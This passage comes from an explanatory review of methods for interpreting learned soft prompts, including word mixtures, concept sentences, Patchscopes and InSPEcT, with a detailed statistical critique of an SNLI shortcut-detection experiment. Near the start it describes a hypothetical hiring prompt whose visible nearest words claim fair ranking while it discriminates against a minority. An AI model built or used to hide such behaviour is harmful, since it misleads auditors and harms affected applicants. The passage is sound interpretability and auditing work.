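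A prompt that uses a shortcut could therefore read as a harmless instruction. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learned prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt, which the company shows customers, describe a fair ranking by merit, but the prompt discriminates against a minority. The same could happen with SNLI if a developer pulled a prompt towards "Compare the two sentences" while training it on data in which "nobody" predicts contradiction. The extra loss term would keep the prompt's nearest words close to that instruction, while the rest of the loss would still reward the shortcut.

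Ordinary training doesn't pull a prompt towards any text, so the experiments don't show how often a misleading reading arises by accident. But the prompts that kept their starting words as nearest words suggest that it could easily happen when a developer starts training from a written task description. The projection may then return that description, whatever the prompt has learned.

### Word mixtures, concept sentences and readable prompts

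Ju and colleagues accepted that a single word can't stand for a learned vector and used a weighted mixture of words instead:

$$p_i \approx \sum_{w} r_{i,w}\, e_w$$

The base version of BERT has 30,522 vocabulary entries but a width of only 768. With about 40 times as many words as dimensions, there are usually infinitely many exact solutions, so a close fit alone doesn't make the words meaningful. Ju and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which gives more weight to words that produce output probabilities similar to the learned prompt's when they replace the learned vector. They considered only the 1,500 most frequent words in the training texts and did not allow negative weights.

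One test of the method used prompts made of known words. For "What exactly things", "What" got 41.3% of the weight at its position and "things" got 30.1%. "Exactly" got only 0.9%, but its near-synonym "completely" got over 20%. For a prompt that began with "cat", which doesn't help in judging films, "cat" got 1.3% and the rest of the weight went to a mix of unrelated words. The method is thus better at recovering words that help with the task.

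On real learned prompts, the mixtures kept much of the performance, scoring 75.2% on SST-2 (78.4% for the original prompt) and 74.2% on AGNews (86.5% for the original). The SST-2 mixtures included "taste", "material" and "quality", which are odd words for judging films, so Ju and colleagues suspected that the prompts relied on shortcuts. They added "The food tastes delicious" to the end of negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable" to the end of positive ones. This cut the accuracy of a prompt trained on the full dataset from 86.9% to 2.5%. Sentences about cats and about "something dark" had nearly the same effect.

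That is strong evidence that the classifier followed any final sentence of praise or criticism, even one that wasn't about the film. It is weaker evidence that the mixtures had identified the cause, because all three added sentences contained words from the mixtures. There was no comparison sentence without them, so a remark about the weather might have had the same effect.

In *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, Chen, Li and He (2024) objected that lists of words are fragmentary and used whole sentences instead. They had GPT-4o write sentences describing each class, and an algorithm chose a varied and representative subset. They approximated the prompt as a product, $P \approx CQ$, where each column of $C$ is the vector for one sentence and $Q$ holds the weights. When the classifier labelled a report that Michael Phelps had won a gold medal as sports,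 the top sentence was "Live coverage and updates of ongoing sporting events."

The approximation $CQ$ performs well, but its accuracy is poor evidence that the sentences describe the prompt. For a one-vector prompt on SST-2 with full training data, it scored 90.7%, against 91.0% for the original. Chen and colleagues started $C$ at the sentence vectors but then trained it along with $Q$, so its columns could drift away from the sentences. They prove that suitable matrices exist for any prompt, but the proof allows $C$ to be anything, including a copy of the prompt's own vectors, so it doesn't show that the sentences describe the prompt either.

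A further difficulty for finding artefacts is that GPT-4o wrote the sentences from the class names, so they describe what a sports report or a positive review *should* be like. If someone used the method on NLI, GPT-4o would be unlikely to propose "the hypothesis mentions a cat" for contradiction. Chen and colleagues noticed explanations that didn't fit, such as "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions" as the top sentence for an article about oil prices. They suggest that a shortcut may be responsible, but the sentences don't identify one.

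Another option is to learn a prompt that is already readable. Patel and colleagues require that the text capture what the prompt does and that a person be able to understand it. A prompt made entirely of real words meets the first requirement because the text is the prompt. They used reinforcement learning to choose words that gave a small language model high accuracy on SST-2. To meet the second requirement, they added a penalty for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts a text.

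Without the perplexity penalty, five-word prompts such as "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" reached 81% accuracy. A small penalty reduced accuracy to 71% and produced "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". With 15-word prompts, the penalty reduced accuracy from 78% to 69%, and the penalised prompt mostly repeated "Site" and "Manager". Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity without adding meaning. The penalty made the prompts more predictable, but they still didn't describe the task.

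### Reading a vector by patching

All these methods interpret the trained vectors as they enter the model. Another approach is to let the model process the vectors first and then generate a description from the result. The simplest version is to put the learned prompt before a question about it, but the prompt may still make the model produce task outputs, as it was trained to do. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a vision-language model couldn't explain its learned prompt because the vectors kept steering it towards detecting objects.

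An indirect procedure did better there. The model described the objects with the learned prompt in place, and a second step condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. That written prompt scored 12.5 on a measure of detection accuracy, but the same procedure without the learned prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the text's value came from something other than the learned prompt. A good description is evidence about a learned prompt only if the model wouldn't have produced it without that prompt.

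Patching takes the learned vectors out of the run in which they steer the output. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, developed it as a general way to read hidden representations. They run a model on one text, copy a hidden representation, and insert it into a run on a second text, the *target prompt*, which they have written so that the model will describe whatever is inserted. In symbols, the operation is

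$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f\!\left(h_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the representation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the first run, and $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the one it overwrites in the second. The function $f$ can convert between models of different widths. When both runs use the same model, $f$ can simply leave the vector as it is.

In one of their examples, the representation of "Wales", the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", gradually incorporates the words before it from layer to layer. The target prompt contains three other names, each with a short description, followed by the placeholder "x". They replaced the representation of "x" with that of "Wales" from the same layer and let Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, continue the text. With the representation from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 5, it described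 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. From layer 6, it described Diana, with the correct dates and a remark about humanitarian work.

That vector may not have contained the dates or the humanitarian work. The layers above the patch hold the model's general knowledge, so they can supply these details once they have identified Diana. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. But the second run doesn't include the first text, so the information that distinguishes Diana from other people must have come through the patched vector.

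Unlike a linear probe, patching needs no training examples or fixed list of answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two on 12 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. Patching was significantly more accurate on six and significantly less accurate on one. For chief executives, its accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 5.0% for the probe. The comparison favoured patching, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared after a patch into *any* layer of the target run, while the probe made only one prediction and often had very few training examples. Still, not needing a fixed list is useful when looking for artefacts, because an auditor may not know which ones to look for.

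### The InSPEcT procedure

Ramati and colleagues' method, InSPEcT (Inspecting Soft Prompts by Eliciting Task descriptions), applies patching to learned prompts. For a prompt of *n* vectors, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the learned prompt alone, without any text to classify.
2. Choose a layer ℓ and copy the *n* hidden representations there, one for each vector of the prompt.
3. Write a target prompt that describes a few other tasks and ends with *n* placeholders, each a plain "x".
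4. Run the same model on the target prompt up to a layer ℓ*, and overwrite the representations of the placeholders with the copies, in order.
5. Let the run continue through the remaining layers and have the model write on from the end of the text.

Here is one of the target prompts Ramati and colleagues used, for a learned prompt of seven vectors. In the actual text, vertical bars separate the parts.

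| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Example task 1 | Categorize customer feedback into different types: bug report, feature request, compliment |
| Example task 2 | Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear |
| Example task 3 | Is the information in this sentence correct?: True, False |
| Placeholders | x x x x x x x |

Each example gives a short instruction followed by a list of labels. If the patched representations act as a task description, the model should continue the pattern by writing out that task and its labels. The output is ordinary text of any length, whereas nearest-word projection always gives *n* words.

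The copies also contain more information than the trained vectors, because a hidden representation from a middle layer can reflect several vectors at once. Ramati and colleagues prefer hidden representations partly for this reason, since training does not require each vector to mean something by itself.

The placeholders can interfere with the result. If the patch happens at layer 8, their positions still hold ordinary "x" representations in the layers below, and every token the model writes can draw on those. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why their descriptions got worse when they patched into later layers. It may also explain oddities in InSPEcT's output, such as a description that begins "xtake a look at the text". In practice, many pairs of ℓ and ℓ* yield nonsense.

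The example tasks could influence the content of a description as well as its form. Ramati and colleagues wrote eight examples, including spam detection, political leaning, and whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. None is a task they tested, but one example, identifying emotions, is close to the sentiment task they did test. They therefore tried two target prompts without examples, one empty and one containing only the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet".

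With the empty prompt, a learned prompt for AGNews produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and other topics. One for SST-2 produced a passage about a reviewer's praise for a film. So a learned prompt can supply the subject matter without the examples. Ramati and colleagues kept the examples because they make the outputs similar enough in form to score automatically.

Some wording from the examples ends up in the descriptions. For SST-5, one description from LLaMA3-8B was "Identify the author of this text: terrible, good, neutral". The three words at the end are correct SST-5 labels, but the instruction appears to come from the Shakespeare and Marlowe example.

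### Scoring the descriptions

Ramati and colleagues tested whether InSPEcT could recover the task a prompt was trained for. They used the same five datasets as Khashabi and colleagues and trained 12 prompts for each dataset, three each of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors. They also saved copies during training to follow a prompt as it improved. They used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used three target prompts, each with different example tasks, to interpret each learned prompt.

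These are some of the accurate descriptions from LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| Dataset | Vectors in the prompt | Description |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 14 | "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative" |
| SST-2 | 7 | "Identify the author's intention in this text: positive, negative or neutral" |
| Subj | 28 | "subjective, objective, or both?" |
| AGNews | 28 | "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics" |
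| AGNews | 56 | "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" |

SST-2 has no neutral class, and AGNews has no politics class. Later layers probably added these extra labels because they usually appear with the rest, as with Diana's dates.

Ramati and colleagues scored the descriptions with two measures. *Class Rate* is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so an SST-2 description with "positive" but not "negative" gets 0.5. *ROUGE-1* measures the overlap of single words with a correct description of the task. They compared each output with 8 to 10 reference descriptions, after removing common words such as "the" and "of", and kept the best score.

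Take the first description in the table and the reference "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative?" Removing the common words leaves "identify, sentiment, text, positive, negative" and "sentiment, sentence, positive, negative". They share three words, which is 3/5 of the description and 3/4 of the reference. In the usual F1 version of ROUGE-1, the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

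A reference that also contained "identify" would give a higher score, which is the reason for using several.

The best descriptions reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9 and a Class Rate of 1.0. On average, both scores rose with the learned prompt's accuracy and length. The two LLaMA3 models showed the same trends, except for a small dip among the most accurate prompts. Ramati and colleagues attribute the dip to prompts with only seven vectors. They suggest that longer prompts are easier to describe because each vector has to hold fewer features of the task.

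The descriptions improve as the prompt's accuracy rises, which is evidence that they depend on what the prompt has learned. If the model were inferring a plausible task from the examples alone, it would describe a barely trained prompt as well as a fully trained one. But the comparison includes prompts saved at different stages of training, so accuracy rises along with everything else that training changes. The trend therefore doesn't show that a better description causes better performance, or that two equally trained prompts differ in accuracy because the model can describe one more clearly.

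The published results leave out TREC because Ramati and colleagues found that its prompts had low accuracy and low-quality descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues later ran InSPEcT on all five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. Their descriptions contained every label for SST-2, Subj and AGNews, 60% of the labels for SST-5 and only 16% for TREC. The TREC output went off topic and gave a "final answer" of 6.

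Class Rate is easy to satisfy because it doesn't penalise extra labels, so a long enough list of topics will include the four in AGNews. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore added an F1 measure that penalises irrelevant words, and AGNews scored 0.44 on it despite its perfect Class Rate. Class Rate also ignores what a word means in context. Their AGNews output began "from the world of business, the world of technology", where "world" counts as a label although it isn't used as one. Similarly, the accurate Subj descriptions that Ramati and colleagues list include "(Learning Objective 1)", where "objective" means a goal.

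ROUGE-1 is fairly good at separating unrelated text from text about the right subject, but not at picking out the descriptions that people consider accurate. Ramati and colleagues had four graduate students rate the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and the ratings had a moderately strong correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. The agreement was best at the low end of the scale. The students gave the lowest rating to 48 of the 58 descriptions with ROUGE-1 scores below 0.2, but gave the top rating to only four of the 36 that scored above 0.8, and half of those 36 got a 2.

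### Missing labels in SST-5

The labels in SST-5 are "terrible", "bad", "neutral", "good" and "great". With the learned prompts, the model classified only 50% to 60% of the reviews correctly, and many of the prompts' descriptions listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggested that these results might be connected, with the prompts steering the model towards only some of the classes and the descriptions revealing which ones.

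To check, they took the prompts whose descriptions had only these three labels and compared the classifier's predictions with the correct answers. Of the reviews that were truly "great", the classifier called 55.4% "great" and 39.8% "good". Of the "terrible" ones, it called 43.1% "terrible" and 50.1% "bad". The classifier therefore often confused the labels missing from the descriptions, "great" and "terrible", with the milder "good" and "bad".

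The match is only partial, because the descriptions omit "great" but the classifier still gave that answer for more than half of the great reviews. Adjacent points on a five-point scale are also hard for any classifier to tell apart, and Khashabi and colleagues got about 50% on SST-5 with a different model. A stronger test would check whether prompts whose descriptions had all five labels confused "good" and "great" less often than these did. The case is still a reasonable lead for someone debugging the classifier. It also shows that a prompt can make the model use a label that its description omits, so an artefact's absence from a description is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

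InSPEcT's example tasks also limit what the descriptions can contain. Each example is an instruction with a list of labels, and nothing in that pattern leads the model to mention that the word "nobody" is associated with the contradiction label. A perfect description of an SNLI prompt in this form would name only the task and its three labels, whether or not the classifier used this shortcut. To search for artefacts, Ramati and colleagues therefore replaced the examples with a direct question about the features used for each label.

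## Combining many descriptions into evidence: the SNLI experiment

For the SNLI prompts, Ramati and colleagues told the model to answer in a short sentence and asked, "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by fourteen placeholders for the patched representations.

Because the question presupposes that there are features to report, a chat model will usually name some, even if the patched representations contain no information about them. A single answer that mentions "outside" is therefore weak evidence that the prompt associates the word with a label, so Ramati and colleagues looked for a pattern across many answers.

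They trained ten prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI, from different random starting values, for eight epochs (passes through the training data). They saved one copy, or *checkpoint*, of each prompt per epoch, for a total of 80. They also generated descriptions of untrained prompts, which they call epoch 0. They don't report which of their language models they used, how accurately the prompts classified SNLI pairs, or how many descriptions they generated from each checkpoint.

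### Counting biased words

They counted three groups of words in the descriptions:

| Group | Source of the words |
|---|---|
| Biased | the table by Wu and colleagues of the five features with the highest *z* for each SNLI label |
| Common | the ten most frequent words in all the descriptions, leaving out digits, words from the question and stopwords (very common words such as "the") |
| Random | ten words drawn at random from all the descriptions |

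They subtracted the group's count at epoch 0 from each count. If biased words occur three times in a description from epoch 2 and once in the description of the untrained prompt, the difference is +2. The subtraction removes words that the model would write regardless of the vectors it received. But the description of an untrained prompt is also a random sample, so if one description serves as the reference for all eight epochs, a chance "no" in it lowers all eight differences.

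Biased words became more frequent early in training, while the common and random words became less frequent. Ramati and colleagues call that decline slight in their 2024 preprint, but it rules out the simplest explanation for the rise in biased words, that the descriptions got longer. Longer descriptions should have made all three groups more frequent.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. The common and random words come from the descriptions themselves, so they can become less frequent. The biased words come from SNLI, and if none of them occurs at epoch 0, their frequency can only stay at zero or rise, so random fluctuation alone will push their average difference up.

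The subject matter of SNLI might also explain the result. Its premises are photo captions, so a prompt trained on them could lead the model to write about people sleeping or standing outside because photos often show this. A better comparison group would be words that are equally common in SNLI but spread evenly across the three labels. If "outside" and "sleeping" became more frequent and those words didn't, the association with a label would be the likely reason.

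The list of biased words has problems of its own. Only nine of the 15 entries in the table are words or word pairs:

- **Entailment:** "outside"
- **Neutral:** "for a", "his", "friends", "tall"
- **Contradiction:** "sleeping", "is sleeping", "nobody", "no"

The other six concern word overlap or the predictions of the hypothesis-only model, so a word count can't include them. For example, a description saying that entailed sentences repeat the premise's words would point to one of the best-documented shortcuts in NLI, but it wouldn't add to the count of biased words. Entailment, the label most affected by overlap, has only one word on the list.

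"No" and "his" cause the opposite problem, because they are common in any English text. An answer such as "No specific features are used" would count as a mention of an artefact. Standard stopword lists contain both words, so the filter would have kept them out of the common group, but the biased group apparently includes them. A program that searches for strings of letters would also find "his" in "this" and "no" in "know", and count "is sleeping" a second time as "sleeping".

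The count would also include descriptions that tie the word to the wrong label. "Entailment: the person is sleeping" would count as much as "Contradiction: the person is sleeping", although SNLI supports only the second. The paper prints none of the SNLI descriptions, so readers can't judge how often this happened.

Checking whether the descriptions link biased words to the right labels would make the evidence much stronger. The test would use only descriptions that connect a biased word with a label, and count how often that label is the one the word predicts in SNLI. If the model picked labels at random, about a third would be right, or 20 out of 60. A result of 45 out of 60 would be hard to attribute to the subject of the photos or to the frequency of "no". The model might still guess some links from general knowledge, such as the one between "nobody" and contradiction, so descriptions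 of untrained prompts would need the same scoring for comparison.

### Comparing the descriptions with the predictions

The word counts concern only what the model writes about a prompt. To connect them with classification, Ramati and colleagues measured *predictive bias*. For a word $w$ and the label $c$ that it favours in SNLI, this is

$$b(w,c) = \frac{\text{examples with } w \text{ predicted as } c \;-\; \text{examples with } w \text{ that truly are } c}{\text{all examples with } w}.$$

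The paper's example is the word "outside", which favours entailment. If 65% of the examples with "outside" are entailments, but the classifier predicts entailment for 70% of all examples with the word, the predictive bias is 5 percentage points.

A classifier that follows the word more often than it should gets a positive value. However, a value of 0 doesn't rule out reliance on the word, because errors in both directions can cancel out.

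A positive value can also have a cause unrelated to the word. If a prompt makes the model answer "entailment" too often for every kind of sentence, its predictive bias for "outside" will be positive even if the word has no influence. This is most likely early in training, when a prompt may strongly favour one label. Subtracting the amount by which the model overpredicts the label on examples without the word would correct for this. If the classifier overpredicts entailment by 5 points with "outside" and by 4 points without it, only 1 point can be attributed to the word.

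The measure is also noisy for rare words. Ramati and colleagues don't say which part of SNLI they used. If it was the test set of 10,000 pairs, "nobody" would occur in only about 40 hypotheses, and one changed prediction would shift its predictive bias by 2.5 points. They also don't say whether a word had to occur in the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues counted words in the premise and the hypothesis separately, and all nine entries on the list are for words in the hypothesis. Including examples that have the word only in the premise would add pairs for which the table gives no evidence of an association.

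Ramati and colleagues calculated predictive bias for every combination of a checkpoint and a biased word, then compared descriptions that contained biased words with descriptions that didn't. Predictive bias was generally positive when the descriptions contained biased words and centred around 0 when they didn't. The histograms of these results run from −10 to 20 points and omit values outside that range. They give no average for either group, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

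To test the difference, they used a sign test. In its usual form, this test takes pairs of values and records only which value in each pair is larger. If chance alone decided, each would be larger half the time. The probability that the same side wins at least $k$ of $n$ pairs is then

$$p = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}.$$

The reported *p*-value is 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 3 in 100 billion. Taken at face value, this leaves almost no doubt that descriptions with biased words are associated with biased predictions.

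But descriptions with and without biased words don't form natural pairs, and the two groups need not be the same size. The paper doesn't explain how the pairs were made. It is also unclear whether a description had to contain the *same* word whose predictive bias was measured or just any word on the list. If any word was enough, a description that mentions "tall" could count as evidence of a bias on "nobody". Ramati and colleagues released their code, which should show the exact word list and how the pairs were made.

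### Why one description is not enough

Ramati and colleagues accept that no single description can be considered fully faithful. The text depends on chance as well as on the learned prompt, because the model samples each token according to its probability. The same checkpoint and question may produce "outside" in one answer and not in the next.

Suppose that a prompt which has learned an artefact leads to a mention of it in 30% of descriptions, and a prompt which hasn't does so in 10%. A single description misses the artefact 70% of the time. If the word does appear, this is only three times as likely under the first prompt as under the second. Now take ten descriptions, four of which contain the word. The ratio becomes

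$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^4 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^6 \approx 18.$$

Taken together, the ten weak clues are fairly good evidence. The calculation assumes that the descriptions are independent draws from one prompt, and that we know how often a prompt without the artefact leads to the word. In the SNLI experiment, the untrained prompts give a rough estimate of that rate.

Random sampling is only one source of variation, and each level of the experiment adds another:

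| Level | Number in the SNLI experiment | What averaging over it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled from one checkpoint | not reported | chance in the choice of tokens |
| Wordings of the question | one given | effects of a particular wording |
| Pairs of layers used for patching | not reported | dependence on one pair |
| Checkpoints of one prompt | eight epochs | fluctuations during training |
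| Starting points | ten | accidents of one training run |
| Biased words | at most nine, if they come only from the table | peculiarities of one word |

Averaging many answers to the same question does not remove any effect of its wording, because every answer shares that effect. Ramati and colleagues say they combine outputs across different target prompts for this reason, and they used three target prompts for each learned prompt when they elicited task descriptions. For SNLI, they report only one question. The design used in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) would suit this case. It compares a question with four harmless rewordings and with two versions that push the model towards a particular answer, using phrases such as "I think the answer is".

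The choice of layers may matter even more, since most pairs yield nonsense. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried all 1,024 pairs in a 32-layer model. The best pair was from layer 27 into layer 0 for one collection of classification tasks, but from layer 22 into layer 1 for a broader collection. They built on the original InSPEcT code, which tries a limited set of pairs, and found no recommended pair in the code or the InSPEcT paper.

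A researcher can choose the pair of layers for task descriptions by comparing the output with the known task. The features that a prompt uses aren't known in advance, so descriptions of them can't be checked in the same way. If someone tried many pairs and kept those whose output sounded like known SNLI artefacts, biased words would become more frequent in the results regardless of what the prompts had learned. Nothing in the paper suggests that Ramati and colleagues did this, but they don't say how they chose the layers for SNLI. An auditor could avoid the problem by choosing the pair on other tasks and fixing it before generating any SNLI descriptions.

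Ramati and colleagues conclude that the combined descriptions give "strong evidence of the model basing its predictions on spurious correlations". They are right that a pattern across ten training runs is far better evidence than one suggestive sentence. But whether the evidence is strong, and whether it shows that the model bases its predictions on these correlations, depends mostly on the comparison with predictive bias. The strength of that comparison depends on how many independent observations went into its tiny *p*-value.

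### How many independent observations?

Suppose an auditor examines 12 checkpoints and every result is positive. If the checkpoints are independent, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/2¹², or 1 in 4,096. But suppose the checkpoints come from only three prompts, with four from each. Successive checkpoints of a prompt have similar vectors and tend to make the same errors, because each continues the training of the one before it. If a prompt's four checkpoints always agree, the auditor has only three independent results, and the probability rises to 1/2³, or 1 in 8.

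Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts. If they had reduced each prompt to one comparison, the smallest p-value a one-sided sign test could have given is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, with all ten comparisons positive. A p-value of 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹ requires at least 35 comparisons, so their test must have treated several observations from the same prompt as separate.

The units may have been the 80 checkpoints, or the 720 combinations of a checkpoint and one of nine words. The same *p*-value would require about 69 of 80 units to be positive (86%), but only about 448 of 720 (62%).

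Treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent is called *pseudoreplication*, and it is common in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined reading tests with several questions about the same passage. On one test, the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Miller also points out that several answers to one question are not independent. Several descriptions of one learned prompt are not independent either.

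*GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, cites a formula from survey research for the size of the problem. If each group contains $m$ observations and any two in a group have a correlation of ρ, the *design effect* is

$$D = 1 + \rho\,(m-1),$$

and $n$ observations are worth only $n/D$ independent ones. If the test used the 720 combinations, each prompt contributed 72 of them. The table shows roughly what would then become of the published *p*-value:

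| Correlation within a prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.00000000003 |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 298 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 89 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 36.5 | 20 | 0.14 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between observations from the same prompt reduces the evidence from overwhelming to moderate. If the units were the 80 checkpoints, the evidence would be stronger, and a correlation of 0.5 would still leave a *p* of about 0.001. The true correlation is unknown, so the effect may well be real and consistent across all ten prompts. But unless observations from the same prompt were almost uncorrelated, the published figure greatly overstates the certainty.

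The prompts also share some of their errors because all ten classify the same examples. A handful of odd sentences with "nobody" could shift every prompt's predictive bias in the same direction. Removing this dependence requires more examples rather than more prompts.

### Training time and differences between words

A correct *p*-value would still leave open why biased words and biased predictions go together. As with the task descriptions and accuracy, both may simply change with training time. Here is an invented case with 100 descriptions from an early epoch and 100 from a late one:

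| | Descriptions with a biased word | Descriptions without one | Predictive bias of every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early epoch | 10 | 90 | 0 points |
| Late epoch | 60 | 40 | 4 points |

All checkpoints from the same epoch have the same predictive bias, so within an epoch, it is unrelated to whether the description contains a biased word. But across the pooled epochs, predictive bias averages 3.4 points for descriptions with a biased word and 1.2 points for those without, only because most of the descriptions with biased words come from the late epoch.

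It is uncertain whether time had this effect in the SNLI experiment. Biased words became more frequent, but predictive bias does not have to grow throughout training. A perfect classifier would have a predictive bias of 0 for every word, so predictive bias may rise while a prompt learns shortcuts and then fall as it learns to compare the two sentences. Pooling the epochs could then hide a real relationship instead of creating a false one.

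Differences between words can mislead in the same way. Suppose the model writes "no" in many descriptions of every prompt, and every prompt overpredicts contradiction for sentences with "no". Suppose also that "tall" is rare in the descriptions and has a predictive bias of 0. If we pool the two words, mentions will correlate with bias, even though the descriptions contain no information about how the prompts differ.

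This matters to a developer who has a single finished prompt. It is already known that SNLI contains artefacts and that training on it tends to produce biased classifiers. The developer needs to know whether the description can distinguish a prompt that relies on "nobody" from an equally well-trained prompt that doesn't. Only comparing prompts at the same epoch, for the same word, can show this.

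### A stronger version of the experiment

One improvement requires only a new analysis of the existing data. Keep all the descriptions of a prompt together, across every epoch, and match them with the predictions of a randomly chosen prompt from the ten. Do this for all ten prompts, using each set of descriptions once. Then measure how well the mentions fit the predictive bias:

$$T = \sum_{i,t,w} m_{\pi(i),t,w}\; b_{i,t,w}$$

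Here $b_{i,t,w}$ is the predictive bias of prompt $i$ at epoch $t$ for word $w$, $m$ is the share of descriptions that mention the word, and $\pi(i)$ is the prompt whose descriptions are matched with the predictions of prompt $i$.

The test repeats this for many random matchings. If the descriptions contain information about individual prompts, *T* should be higher for the true matching, in which every prompt keeps its own descriptions, than for nearly all the others. Training time can't produce this result, because every matching compares descriptions and predictions from the same epoch. Differences between words can't produce it either, because each word is compared only with itself. It doesn't matter how similar one prompt's checkpoints are, because whole prompts change places. Ten prompts allow about 3.6 million matchings, so the test could detect a consistent effect.

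A test of this kind shows whether there is a relationship, but not how large it is. For the size, the auditor can use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw ten prompts at random from the original ten. The same prompt may come up more than once.
2. Keep all the checkpoints and descriptions of each prompt drawn.
3. For each epoch and word, compare the predictive bias of prompts whose descriptions mention the word with that of the others, and average the differences.
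4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages gives a range for the effect.

Researchers already use this approach for related problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases, and the software library *evalci* (2026) can resample groups of repeated answers. The closest precedent is *The MultiBERTs* (2021), in which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 times from different random seeds, because a finding about one trained model may not hold for the training procedure in general. Their bootstrap resamples the training runs and the test examples at the same time. Applied to SNLI, it would also account for all ten prompts classifying the same few sentences with "nobody".

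Ten prompts are rather few for a bootstrap. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard corrections, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly when the data are limited. Training more prompts is the more direct solution, and 40 new starting points would help far more than 40 extra checkpoints of the same ten prompts.

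The experiment also lacks a control group of prompts that learned the same task from data without the artefacts. The untrained prompts can't fill this role, because they differ from the trained ones in everything that training changes, including any knowledge of NLI and of photo captions.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used such a control in a study of restaurant reviews. In the main training data, mentions of ambiance were correlated with the rating. The study also trained a control model on data without this correlation. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance lost accuracy. Results were averaged over at least ten training runs.

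For SNLI, suitable training data already exist. Wu and colleagues generated new sentence pairs with a language model and filtered out examples that strengthened the known artefacts. The highest *z* fell from over 400 in SNLI to about 17 in the new dataset. BERT trained on the new data scored 88.1% on the ordinary SNLI test, compared with 90.5% after training on the original, so a model can still learn the task from the new data. The full dataset has about 928,000 pairs, but Wu and colleagues also tested a version with 549,000, the same number as in their copy of SNLI. Using that version would keep dataset size from affecting the comparison.

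An experimenter could train two prompts from each set of starting values, one on SNLI and one on the filtered data, and compare them at the same epoch. Sellam and colleagues recommend this paired design because it removes variation that the two prompts in a pair share. If the descriptions reflect what a prompt has learned, the SNLI prompt's descriptions should contain more biased words tied to the right labels, and its predictions should be more biased. If both prompts' descriptions contained the same number of biased words, the words would probably come from the question or the subject matter.

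The filtered data are not a perfect control. Many of the sentences are machine-written, so the two datasets differ in style as well as in their artefacts. Some negation also remains. "Nothing" and "is no" are among the features most strongly associated with contradiction in the filtered data, though far more weakly than "nobody" was in SNLI. It would help to add a second set of control prompts, trained on the original SNLI pairs with randomly shuffled labels. The training sentences would be the same, including every "nobody" and "sleeping", but no word would predict a label. These prompts couldn't learn the task either, so they can't replace the filtered data. But if their descriptions contained as many biased words as those of the ordinary prompts, the subject matter alone could explain the words.

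## Whether a description states what the prompt does

Suppose a learned prompt makes a model label SNLI pairs by cue words alone, with "nobody" leading to contradiction, "outside" to entailment and so on. Here are three descriptions that the model might write of it:

| Description | Plausible | Names the task | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Label the pair of sentences: entailment, neutral, contradiction" | yes | yes | no |
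| "Answer contradiction if the second sentence contains nobody" | less so | no | yes, as far as it goes |
| "Decide whether the text is positive or negative" | yes | no | no |

A description is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it states what drives the model's predictions. An auditor would readily accept the first description, which leaves out the shortcut, and might dismiss the second as noise. A real prompt probably combines shortcuts with some comparison of the two sentences, so the first description could be partly faithful and still omit the shortcuts the auditor is looking for.

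Ramati and colleagues write that descriptions become more faithful as a prompt's accuracy rises, but they base this on Class Rate and ROUGE-1, which measure whether a description names the task. The first description above would get a Class Rate of 1.0 and the second only 0.33, so faithfulness has to be tested in other ways.

### Removing the example tasks

InSPEcT still produced relevant labels when the target prompt was empty or contained only "Lorem ipsum", so the example tasks can't be the only source of a description's content. The two learned prompts in these trials had accuracies of 95% on AGNews and 93% on SST-2.

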